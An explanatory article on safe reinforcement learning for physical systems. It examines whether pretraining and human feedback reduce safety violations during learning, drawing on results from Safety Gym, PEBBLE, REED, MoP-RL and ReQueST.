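# Safety and robustness of reinforcement learning in cyber-physical systems: does pretrained and human-guided training reduce unsafe exploration?

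## What is unsafe exploration, and how is it counted?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers apply it to cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes, such as a building, a power grid or a robot, that software senses and controls. Mistakes in these systems can cause physical harm, such as a damaged transformer on a power grid. Unsafe exploration means breaking a safety limit through an action taken in order to learn. Some researchers hope to reduce it with human feedback and with pretraining, which means training the program on recorded data, in simulation or on other tasks before it learns on the real system. Judging whether these methods work requires defining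 a violation and deciding which violations to count.

### Learning by trial and error

One use of reinforcement learning is a program that controls the cooling of an office building with a server room in the basement. Every five minutes, the program reads the *state*, which here is the temperature of each room, the weather, the time of day and the load on the chiller. It then picks an *action*, such as a new temperature for the chilled water. Five minutes later it reads the next state and receives a *reward*, here minus the electricity used. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, usually a neural network, and training changes it to increase the long-run total reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where experts supply examples of the right answer. Reinforcement learning suits problems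 where the goal is obvious but it isn't clear how to reach it.

Nobody gives the controller the right chilled-water temperature, so it has to find it by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain and learning from what happens. A common method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that this ignores risk. It can cause catastrophic failures during learning, and more failures afterwards if the random actions continue. Warmer water saves a little electricity on a mild night and no one notices, but on a hot afternoon with the servers at full load, it pushes the basement past its temperature limit.

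That overheated server room is a typical *violation*, an event in which a system breaks a stated safety limit. Other typical violations are an overvoltage in a power grid, a collision for a car, and a fall for a legged robot. Early in training, violations come both from random actions and from the policy itself, which is still bad. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at the start of training and could hit a nearby worker. A car or a power grid is harder to fence off than a robot arm.

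### The constrained Markov decision process

If the cooling plant's reward depends only on electricity use, the best policy is to switch the chiller off. The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty whenever the server room overheats, but someone has to choose its size. OpenAI gives the example of a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving earns more than careful driving. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, that no one can work out in advance how safe a policy a given penalty will produce. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe policy, and with one that is too large the agent may learn nothing.

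Their preferred alternative is to fix the acceptable amount of danger and leave the penalty to the algorithm. The formal version is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It keeps a safety cost c separate from the reward r and poses this problem:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here T is the number of steps in an episode (one run of the task, such as a day of cooling), and E is the expected value, the average over very many episodes. A human chooses the *cost budget*, d. In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking over a vase, and 0 otherwise.

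Ray and colleagues set d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, and *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) still gives nearly all its baselines a budget of 25. Over 1,000 steps, that budget allows unsafe behavior on 2.5% of them. For the cooling plant, with 288 decisions a day, this means about 36 minutes of overheating daily, which might be tolerable if the room is only slightly too warm. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, it would allow an unsafe step every four seconds on average. A policy can therefore satisfy its constraint and still take unsafe steps, and how serious that is depends on what the cost stands for.

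The budget also limits only the average number of unsafe steps per episode. A policy with no unsafe steps in nine episodes and 250 in a tenth averages exactly 25, so it passes. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) warn that a self-driving car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe, and that even a 0.99 probability of landing safely may be too low for an aircraft.

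A stricter rule limits the cost of every step, requiring c_t ≤ ε for all t, where ε is the largest cost allowed in one step. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call such limits instantaneous and call budgets cumulative. Limits on probability, such as a rule that at most 1% of episodes may exceed a given total cost, fall between the two. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that most methods built on the constrained Markov decision process optimise cumulative cost, and only a few deal with the cost of each step.

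The right form depends on the harm. Wear on a robot's joints adds up, so it is sensible to limit the average. An average is a poor limit for collisions, because nine safe trips don't make a collision on the tenth acceptable. Even harms that add up can require a stricter limit. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. A car that meets this limit only on average will run out of charge on some trips.

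Sootla and colleagues require every episode to stay within the budget. They add the remaining budget to the state, where it starts at d and shrinks with each unsafe step, and they penalize any step taken after it runs out. The policy can then choose safer actions as the budget shrinks. An infinite penalty would make the limit hold with probability one, and in practice they approximate this with a large finite penalty. Even the exact guarantee covers only the episode's total. A limit that must hold at every moment, as in a cooling plant or a car, more often relies on a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect.

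### The Lagrangian method

The usual baseline for the average-cost problem automates the adjustable collision fine. It combines reward and cost into a single score,

reward − λ × (cost − d),

where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. Training alternates between two moves. The algorithm improves the policy against this score with λ held fixed, and then it updates λ from the cost it has just observed:

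λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The learning rate η (eta) sets how fast the weight λ changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violations, which rises while cost is over its limit and can fall once the policy is safely under it.

Suppose that d = 25, η = 0.01 and the weight λ starts at 0. If the first batch of episodes has an average cost of 60, λ rises to 0 + 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so each unsafe step now lowers the score as much as losing 0.35 units of reward. If the next batch averages 50, λ rises to 0.60. If a later batch averages 20, λ falls by 0.05. The max(0, …) stops λ from going negative, which would reward the policy for unsafe steps. These settings are realistic, since Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting weight of 0, among other values, in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by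 PID Lagrangian Methods*.

The policy that incurred the cost of 60 did so with no penalty, because the weight λ grows only after violations have happened. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, between updates for their simpler robots. At a cost of 60 per episode, that is 1,800 unsafe steps before λ first changes. Stooke and colleagues rescale the policy update to weight reward and cost in the ratio 1 to λ, so after the first update, when λ is 0.35, cost gets only about a quarter of the total weight. If the cost stayed at 60, it would not reach equal weight until the third update, after 5,400 unsafe steps. Raising η would make λ grow faster, but the proofs that the method converges rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that many violating rounds may pass before the penalty takes full effect.

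Another problem is that λ responds to cost with a delay. λ keeps rising as long as cost is above the budget of 25, so it peaks just as cost gets back down to 25, and the policy becomes too cautious. λ then falls for as long as cost stays under budget, and it reaches its lowest point just as cost rises past 25 again. Stooke and colleagues observed these oscillations, or slow overshoot, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. A larger η reduced the swings in cost but eventually lowered the reward, because λ then jumped between extremes.

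Their remedy, taken from control engineering, adds one term proportional to the current excess cost and another that responds when cost is rising. In the example above, a proportional coefficient of 0.25, one of the values they tested, would raise λ to 9.1 after the first batch instead of 0.35, ignoring some smoothing. The second term can respond before the average cost exceeds the budget. These additions damped the oscillations considerably. All the terms still depend on observed cost, so the robot has to do unsafe things before any of them can respond.

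Later work confirms both the usefulness of the method and its weakness. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which the controller receives simulated camera images, reports that the plain Lagrangian version of a standard algorithm stayed close to its budget but fluctuated too much to comply consistently, while the version with the control-engineering terms met its limits consistently. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts the harder task of learning a separate weight for each state, and describes instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single weight. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for λ to reduce oscillation, and tests it only in simulation.

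When the Lagrangian method converges, it tends to settle at the maximum amount of violation its threshold allows. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the Lagrangian baseline always did this in two Safety Gym tasks. This is to be expected when riskier behavior brings more reward, as it does when hazards lie on the way to the goal.

Setting d to zero turns the average limit into a per-moment one, because costs are never negative and an expected total of zero therefore means no violations at all. But the term (cost − d) can then never be negative either, so λ can only rise or stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that the Lagrangian baselines could not earn a reasonable reward with a threshold of zero, and attributes this to unstable training.

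Ray and colleagues observe that standard methods that learn only from fresh experience, without a model of the system or a memory of old data, must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez hold that no learner can completely avoid undesirable outcomes without some outside knowledge of its environment. A pretrained policy or human judgements can supply such knowledge.

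### Three counts of violations

Papers on safe reinforcement learning report numbers of violations that look alike and measure different things. There are three to keep apart:

- **Violations in simulation.** A simulated robot hits a simulated vase. Nothing breaks, and the designer can run the episode a million times.
- **Violations on the real system while it learns.** The server room overheats because the controller was finding out how warm the water could be.
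- **Violations by the finished policy.** Training has stopped, and someone measures how often the resulting controller breaks its limits.

Pretraining and human guidance reduce unsafe exploration if they reduce safety violations on the real system during learning. Violations in simulation harm nobody, and pretraining may well increase them, since one purpose of a simulator is to let crashes happen there. The finished policy's safety record matters to the people the controller affects, but it excludes violations that occurred during learning.

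The safety of a finished policy can be a poor guide to how safe its training was, even in a simulator where both are easy to measure. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) compares Simmer with the Lagrangian method in Stooke and colleagues' improved form. On a task in which a simple robot drives to a goal past hazards, the finished policies were practically equal, with 24.6 unsafe steps per episode for Simmer and 25.6 for the Lagrangian method. Over the whole of training, however, Simmer had 1.77 unsafe steps per hundred and the Lagrangian method had 2.51, about 42% more. When a wheeled car replaced the simple robot, the Lagrangian method's finished policy had fewer unsafe steps per episode than Simmer's, 22.7 against 25.3 (a difference within the noise), but its training run had 43% more.

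Part of the gap comes from how researchers test a finished policy. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* evaluates each policy over 50 episodes using its average action in each state, without the random variation that drives exploration. The paper's own method also uses a fixed penalty weight in training, partly to encourage exploration, and an adjusted weight at test time, when it commits fewer violations, as expected. This is a valid way to measure the finished policy, but it excludes the behaviour that unsafe exploration refers to.

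Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both the final policy's cost and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They tested five algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, with three runs each: the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty at every update. The averages below are percentages of the figures for plain PPO, which ignores safety.

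| Algorithm | Reward | Cost rate over training | Final cost above budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 109% | 100% | 113% |
| CPO | 78% | 65% | 59% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 27% | 2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 25% | 3% |

The Lagrangian versions nearly eliminated the final policy's excess over the budget, but lost two thirds or more of the reward. Over training, they still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the algorithms that ignored safety. The two safety columns are not strictly comparable, because the cost rate includes violations that the budget permits, though these would also occur on a real machine. On the six tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian became safer by failing to learn the task, earning about 0% of plain PPO's reward.

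A rate can also make training look safer than it was. Training for the simpler robots ran to ten million steps, so a run that met its target rate of 0.025 could include 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a very long run can average out a bad start, and that wild swings in cost can produce the same rate as steady behaviour. For a physical plant, one would also want the total number of violations, their severity and the hours of operation.

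All of the figures above, including the cost rates, come from simulation. They are a proxy for what might happen if the same learner started work on a real machine. Some violations there would have other causes, such as a failed pump that lets a server room overheat. To attribute violations to exploration, researchers therefore need a comparison, ideally with the same plant under its old controller. They also need a learner that started without pretraining before they can credit pretraining with a reduction. If the designer freezes the policy before installing it, no exploration takes place on the real system, and only the finished policy's violations can be counted there.

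### Robustness and the sim-to-real gap

A real system behaves differently from the simulator in which its controller was trained. The simulated chiller may respond at once where the real one takes ten minutes, or the model may leave out the heat from a new rack of servers. Researchers call this difference the *sim-to-real gap*, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez warn that it can make a controller fail or behave unpredictably once in service. It also means that violations counted in a simulator are limited evidence about a real machine. This mattered in practice, because a 2022 survey by Gu and colleagues found that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations, many of which took no account of safety.

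*Robustness* means keeping performance and safety when conditions differ from those in training, whether because of a flawed simulator, a faulty sensor or a heatwave. One formal version defines the robust policy as the one with the highest worst-case reward across a stated set of possible environments. How much this protects a system depends largely on which environments the set includes. For example, a cooling policy that copes with any outdoor temperature up to 35 °C may still fail at 40 °C, or at 25 °C with a broken fan.

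## Why might pretraining and human feedback make learning safer?

Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose two sources for the outside knowledge that a learner needs. Human judgements replace a hand-written reward, and *self-supervised* pretraining teaches the controller how its surroundings behave. Self-supervised training takes its targets from the data itself, such as the next sensor reading in a log, so nobody has to label them. Kaufmann et al. expect pretraining to reduce the number of questions people must answer and to improve safety, robustness, exploration of the reward, and transfer between tasks.

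### Rewards that are hard to write

The argument starts with defining the reward, which is fairly easy for a cooling plant because meters report both electricity use and temperature. It is harder for driving, where Kaufmann and colleagues list travel time, fuel, safety and the passenger's experience as factors, and note that the right balance may depend on the time of day or the passenger's mood.

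*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that trained driving policies and works out the score of a whole trip for the nine where this was possible. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked. The paper also calculates how rare collisions must be before each reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. (One of the nine was written for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.) A better learning algorithm would not fix this, because it would only pursue the wrong reward more effectively.

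Checking a reward is also difficult. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from a set of eight sanity checks done by hand, some of which are impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) replaces the written reward with a *reward model*, a network trained on human feedback to score behaviour. Its best-known use is in ChatGPT, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025), many of its basic techniques come from control and robotics. The feedback is usually a comparison, in which a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.

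The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects these choices to rewards. Let R_A be the sum of the reward model's scores over all the steps of clip A, and R_B the same for clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A scores 2.0 and clip B scores 1.0, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the person's actual choices more probable. The error for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the chosen clip. It is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so the less expected choice changes the network more.

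Only the difference between the scores matters, so clips that score 12 and 11 also give a 73% probability that the first is preferred. The model can therefore rank two clips of an overheating server room without indicating that both broke the temperature limit, unlike a constrained Markov decision process, which sets limits through cost budgets.

Human feedback might make learning safer because people can communicate trade-offs by example. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a reward model with access to a car's internal camera could learn that people want gentler driving when a child is on board. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) gives a simulated example of what feedback can fix. With the benchmark's hand-written reward, a two-legged robot earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

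### Five expected benefits

A small colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and a reward model trained from scratch has to learn which of them matter from a few hundred comparisons. Pretraining is supposed to do most of this learning in advance. One form, *state representation learning*, compresses raw sensor data into a shorter list of useful quantities. In their talk slides, Kaufmann and colleagues contrast the colour value of a single pixel with the distance to a pedestrian, and summarise the idea as "Learn concepts first, then preferences." A reward model that starts with these concepts should need fewer human answers.

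The safety benefit depends on also pretraining a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what the system will do after a given action. Without a world model, people can only compare clips of what the system has really done. The model lets the software generate hypothetical behaviour and ask people to judge it, which is called query synthesis. Someone could then reject a clip of a car running a red light without any real car having run it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a world model allows two separate policies, one that explores inside the model and a conservative one that gathers data in the real world.

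They expect the same technique to improve robustness. Rare events seldom appear in recorded experience, so a reward model trained on recordings has little basis for scoring them. Synthesised clips could cover those events, and software could choose clips that fill gaps in what the reward model has learned about human preferences. This would make the reward model more robust, but not necessarily the whole controller. If a fan breaks in a cooling plant, the controller needs a policy that can handle the fault as well as a reward model that scores the situation sensibly.

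Reward exploration means seeking out behaviour that the reward model can't yet score with confidence. An agent that earns a bonus for novel states learns to return to states that are no longer novel. With a world model, it can practise reaching new states inside the model and then go to them directly. Kaufmann and colleagues point to earlier work that did this for unfamiliar states, and suggest doing the same for uncertain rewards.

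The exploration policy in this proposal trains in imagination but runs on the real system. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to keep the real-world policy conservative, because behaviour that nobody has judged may well be dangerous. *UBP2* (2026), a recent version of the idea, plans towards high predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the system's dynamics and the long-term value of a state. It succeeded earlier than methods without such a bonus on most of its tasks. Early success is useful, but its plans are optimistic about unknown dynamics, and near a safety limit a plant operator would usually want them to be cautious.

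Transfer is the simplest of the five. If a robot arm has a good model of how its joints move, the model is still valid when the arm gets a new job, so it only has to learn the new preferences. This holds as long as the dynamics stay the same, but they can change, as when a new rack of servers in a building's basement alters its thermal dynamics.

All five are expectations. This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and it describes real-world applications of reinforcement learning as sparse. It cites robotic manipulation and robots that hand objects to people as physical uses of RLHF.

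### Knowing the system and knowing how to act

Later work often uses the word pretraining differently, to mean a *prior policy*, a cautious policy in place before real-world learning starts. For instance, in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) first learn a safe initial policy from expert demonstrations and then improve it with human preferences. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also belongs to this line of work.

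A prior policy directly affects unsafe exploration because it determines the machine's first actions. A representation doesn't choose actions, so a car with an excellent representation of the road but an untrained policy still steers at random. A world model lets a policy practise before it controls the real machine, but how much this helps depends on the model's accuracy. Evidence that prior policies reduce violations is therefore not evidence for Kaufmann and colleagues' proposal, or vice versa.

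### Fewer labels, but the same trial and error

The first of the five benefits is the best supported. PEBBLE, an RLHF method from Lee and colleagues (2021), includes a form of pretraining. At the start of training, the robot moves randomly, and clips of random twitching are hard to judge. PEBBLE therefore lets the simulated robot explore for 10,000 steps without feedback, so that the first clips show a variety of behaviour. It also reuses old experience, rescoring it each time the reward model changes.

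Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs each. In most experiments, a program stood in for the human teacher and chose whichever clip had the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these comparisons, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm given the true reward directly. An earlier method did not match its own algorithm given the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. Pretraining explains only part of PEBBLE's result. On the four-legged robot, where the parts were tested separately, rescoring old experience made a large difference and pretraining added a further improvement.

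*Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) comes closer to what Kaufmann and colleagues have in mind, and the position paper cites its experiment for reducing the number of labels needed. The method, REED, trains a network to encode each state and action so that a simple calculation on the code predicts the next state. The reward model is one small layer on top of this code. Two different movements with the same result should have similar codes, so one human answer can inform the score of both.

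The table shows the reward earned during training, as a percentage of what the algorithm earned with the true reward. REED came in two versions, and its figures are for whichever did better on each task.

| Simulated task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE with REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 21% | 66% | 74% |
| Four-legged walking | 38% | 83% | 56% |
| Running | 35% | 70% | 86% |

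Averaged over the three tasks, 50 labels with REED did about as well as 500 without it (73% against 72%), although individual runs varied a lot. A follow-up, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023), also claims a tenfold reduction in labels. In a control experiment, the network learned to recognise altered versions of the same image instead of learning dynamics. With 50 labels on the two-legged task, this did no better than plain PEBBLE, so the benefit does seem to come from learning dynamics.

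REED saved fewer labels on robot-arm tasks. It made no difference on a button-pressing task with 10,000 labels, and one of its two versions failed completely when the network began to encode every state the same way. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the data. When the robot worked from camera images, the case that motivates the argument, REED still saved labels, but on some tasks neither PEBBLE nor REED learned a usable reward. All the feedback came from simulated teachers.

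REED's network learns from steps the robot has already taken, and it starts after PEBBLE's exploration phase, so REED also isn't pretraining in the strict sense. On a real robot, any damage from those steps would happen before REED could learn from them.

Labels measure human effort, so needing fewer of them doesn't mean that the machine commits fewer safety violations. For two of their three walking and running robots, Lee and colleagues held ten question sessions, 20,000 steps apart, whether the total budget was 1,400 questions or 400. Only the number of questions per session changed, from 140 to 40. The smaller budget saved 1,000 human answers but did not reduce the amount of trial and error between the first session and the last. Metcalf and colleagues likewise ended the feedback at the same episode for every budget.

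Labels may also improve safety indirectly. Metcalf and colleagues found that policies learned faster with REED, and a robot that walks well sooner should spend less time falling over. Scoring dangerous behaviour more accurately might also discourage it earlier. Both mechanisms seem plausible to me, but neither group counted falls or collisions, so their experiments can't show how large the effect is.

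### When pretraining is the dangerous part

PEBBLE's pretraining phase could make matters worse on a real machine. It pays the robot to reach states that are unlike those it has already visited. The reward for a state s is

r(s) = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among past states)

where k is a small fixed number. Imagine the same rule in the cooling plant, with room temperature as the only measurement. At 22 °C, an ordinary temperature, the k-th nearest past reading might be 0.5 °C away, which gives a reward of −0.7. If the room has never been above 27 °C, then heating it to 40 °C puts the nearest readings at least 13 °C away and earns about 2.6. The controller would be paid for overheating the servers, and nothing in the formula would count against it. At one decision every five minutes, 10,000 steps of this would take 35 days.

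Lee and colleagues worked only in simulation, where exploration is harmless, and do not claim that their pretraining is safe. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) applies the same technique to drones because, as in PEBBLE, the policy has no guidance until a reward model exists.

Research on related methods suggests that the danger is real. *Do's and Don'ts* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that robots left to discover varied skills without a reward may learn to trip and roll, or move into pitfalls and hazardous areas. Its method steers the learning with fewer than eight instruction videos of good and bad behaviour. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses human preferences for a similar purpose, in simulated rooms with hazards to avoid.

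People who work with real robots add their own protections. *SLAC* (2025) moves exploration into a simulator and penalizes large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force, because a robot exploring without safeguards could suffer irreversible damage. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) let a real four-legged robot discover ways of walking from five hours of data. Because falls can damage the robot, they defined by hand a set of safe states in which it is upright, and constrained each skill's expected safety cost to be at or below zero.

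Both measures are sensible, but they required a person to write down what counts as unsafe. That is easy enough for an upright posture, but for driving it brings back much of the problem that human feedback was meant to solve.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest a different kind of pretraining from PEBBLE's, using data that is already available or unlabelled interactions with the environment, so none of this refutes them. Learning from years of logs from a well-run cooling plant causes no extra violations, but the logs contain few overheated rooms, so a world model trained on them has little data on the situations that people need to judge. Deliberate exploration would supply the missing data, but only by causing rooms to overheat. A simulator avoids this dilemma only if it is accurate near the safety limits.

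### Conditions for the argument to hold

For pretraining and human feedback to reduce unsafe exploration in the way Kaufmann and colleagues describe, several things would have to be true, and experiments could check each of them:

1. Collecting the pretraining data causes few violations on the real system. The count has to start on the first day of data collection, since starting it when feedback begins would hide a phase like PEBBLE's.
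2. The world model predicts dangerous outcomes correctly, including ones that are rare in its data. One could leave all recorded incidents out of the training data and see whether the model predicts them from the events just before.
3. People recognise danger in imagined clips, and the reward model then gives low scores to similar behaviour on the real machine.
4. The controller avoids such behaviour while it is still learning, even if it also earns a bonus for exploring. This calls for two learners on the same system with the same number of human answers, one of them without pretraining, and a comparison of their total violations.
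5. The benefit survives a change of task or equipment. A world model from last year's plant should still lead to fewer violations after the new servers arrive, or at least not to more than starting again from nothing.

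## Can a controller learn about danger from imagined behaviour?

Kaufmann and colleagues' safety argument depends on query synthesis, in which people judge behaviour that a world model generates. The idea comes from ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. The method is meant to teach a controller which states are dangerous without the real system having to enter them.

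### From recordings to a controller

ReQueST works as follows:

1. A person or a program operates the real system while software logs every state and action. Nobody scores anything yet.
2. A world model trains on the log.
3. Software uses the world model to generate short clips of behaviour that never took place.
4. A person labels each moment of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. A reward model learns to predict these labels, each of which carries a fixed reward. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the person is satisfied with the reward model.
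6. The finished controller acts by planning. It tries out sequences of actions in the world model, scores them with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

The controller learns nothing on the real system after step 1, so any unsafe exploration happens while someone is recording data. Violations in step 6 are failures of the finished controller.

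Most randomly generated clips would waste the person's time, so the software searches for useful ones. It looks for the clip that maximises

J(clip) + β log p(clip)

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the probability of the clip according to the world model, and β sets how much realism matters. With β at zero, the software may show situations that could never follow from one another. With a very large β, it shows only what the world model predicts.

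ReQueST uses four versions of J. The first favours clips for which several copies of the reward model predict different rewards, and the second favours clips unlike those already labelled. The third favours clips with high predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores as good. The fourth favours clips with low predicted reward, which for a cooling plant would mean clips of an overheating server room. In Car Racing, a simple top-down driving game, leaving out the fourth version hurt results the most, because unsafe states were otherwise rare in the data.

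The best-known safety result comes from a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal and a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines showed the user only real behaviour from training, which rarely went near the trap. They recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

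This result is about asking good questions and provides little evidence about world models. Reddy and colleagues wrote the map's dynamics by hand and set β to zero, so the software could place the agent anywhere on the map and ask about that point. They call the task a sanity check, designed so that setting β to zero should succeed. A program answered the questions in place of a person.

"Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior" used random driving to train a world model for Car Racing, and ReQueST again beat the baselines. The paper acknowledges that random driving may visit unsafe states, but argues that one world model can serve any number of later tasks, so the driving need not be repeated for each. It also suggests training the model on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

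### The cost of the recordings

MoP-RL shows that this initial burden can be large. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) replaced ReQueST's labels with comparisons between clips taken from the planner's search. The planner tries a batch of action sequences in the world model, keeps the best, samples a new batch around them and repeats. Early batches are varied and later ones are closer to sequences the reward model scores highly, so the search supplies a range of clips without extra work. Unlike ReQueST, MoP-RL keeps acting in the environment while it collects feedback, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

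Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which has no world model, using the same number of simulated human answers for each. The table shows the total trials for each method, including those run before feedback began. The MoP-RL figures are for versions without human demonstrations.

| Simulated task | Method | Trials before feedback | Trials during feedback | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
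| Maze, from coordinates | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
| Maze, from coordinates | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% success |
| Maze, from images | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% success |
| Maze, from images | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | reward −46.1 |
| Scratching an itch | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | reward −26.9 |

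MoP-RL needed far fewer trials once feedback began, but more in total on two of the three tasks. In the itch task, a robot arm has to touch a person's arm without pressing too hard, and MoP-RL spent its first 2,500 trials on novelty-seeking exploration. With a real robot and a real person, most of the risk would come from that phase.

If both methods reused their first phase for later users, their total trials in the simpler maze would be equal after five users. Liu and colleagues did not count collisions or excessive force, so the number of trials is only a rough guide to danger. They leave safety-critical tasks to future work.

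### Apples, cliffs and 160 hours of recordings

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with data from people at every stage. Their agent moves through a simulated 3D arena, which it sees as a small first-person camera image. It has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the edge. Each version comes in three sizes, and the smaller ones leave less room for error.

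Twenty contractors each spent eight hours recording the arena, with instructions to explore as widely as possible without falling off. They produced 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each, or about ten million images. The world model took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors.

A contractor then watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 of these *reward sketches* covered random clips, and another 200 covered clips that the software had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. The sketches took ten person-hours.

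For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained R2D2, a standard algorithm with no world model, by trial and error in the arena itself. R2D2 received the true reward, +1 for each apple and −1 for a fall. Larger penalties of −5 and −10 stopped the training from converging. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors caused all of them while recording.

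The finished ReQueST agent rarely fell, but it ate only two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

All of ReQueST's training falls happened during recording, so any method that trained on the same recordings without further trials would have had the same number. The 3-to-20 ratio therefore compares the caution of people with the trial and error of an untrained network that had no access to their data. The reduction in falls is still real if people can operate the system safely, but the comparison doesn't show that judging imagined clips made training safer than, say, imitating the contractors would have. Rahtz and colleagues argue that imitation would limit the agent to the quality of its demonstrations, but that argument concerns performance rather than safety.

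The count also leaves out the trials used for tuning. Rahtz and colleagues were dissatisfied with their offline checks of reward models, so they chose the settings by testing the resulting agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world. They also tuned R2D2 by trial, so the omission may not favour ReQueST, but on a physical machine every tuning run would have to be included in the count.

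In a more informative experiment, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the world model needed recordings of the contractors' accidental falls to represent danger. They removed every recording with an unsafe state, trained a new world model, collected new sketches on its clips and trained new reward models. The finished agent was about as safe as the original, so it had learned to avoid falling without any recorded falls.

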